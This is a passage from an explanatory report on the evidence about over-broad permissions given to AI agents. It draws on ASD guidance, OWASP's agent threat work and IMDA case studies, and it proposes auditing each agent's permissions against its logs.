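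The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design agents. They mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox, but they don't say how common such cases are.

There is some evidence that companies use the guidance. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who lead OWASP's work on agents, report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's list of threats or build it into their products, and that NVIDIA draws on OWASP's guide to threat modelling. But this evidence comes from people who promote the guidance, and customers of a vendor that cites the list may still give their agents administrator rights.

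IMDA's case studies have a similar weakness. They come from companies that chose to contribute, and most describe how a system is supposed to work. The City Developments case is an exception because an outside consultancy tested whether the company's access limits worked. However, IMDA's account covers only the test method, not the results.

An auditor could get better evidence by listing each agent's permissions, checking them against several months of logs and asking the agent's owner to justify any that weren't used. The share of unused permissions would overstate the excess, because some would be needed for rare tasks. Any organisation with IMDA's central list of agents and decent logs could do this for its own agents now.
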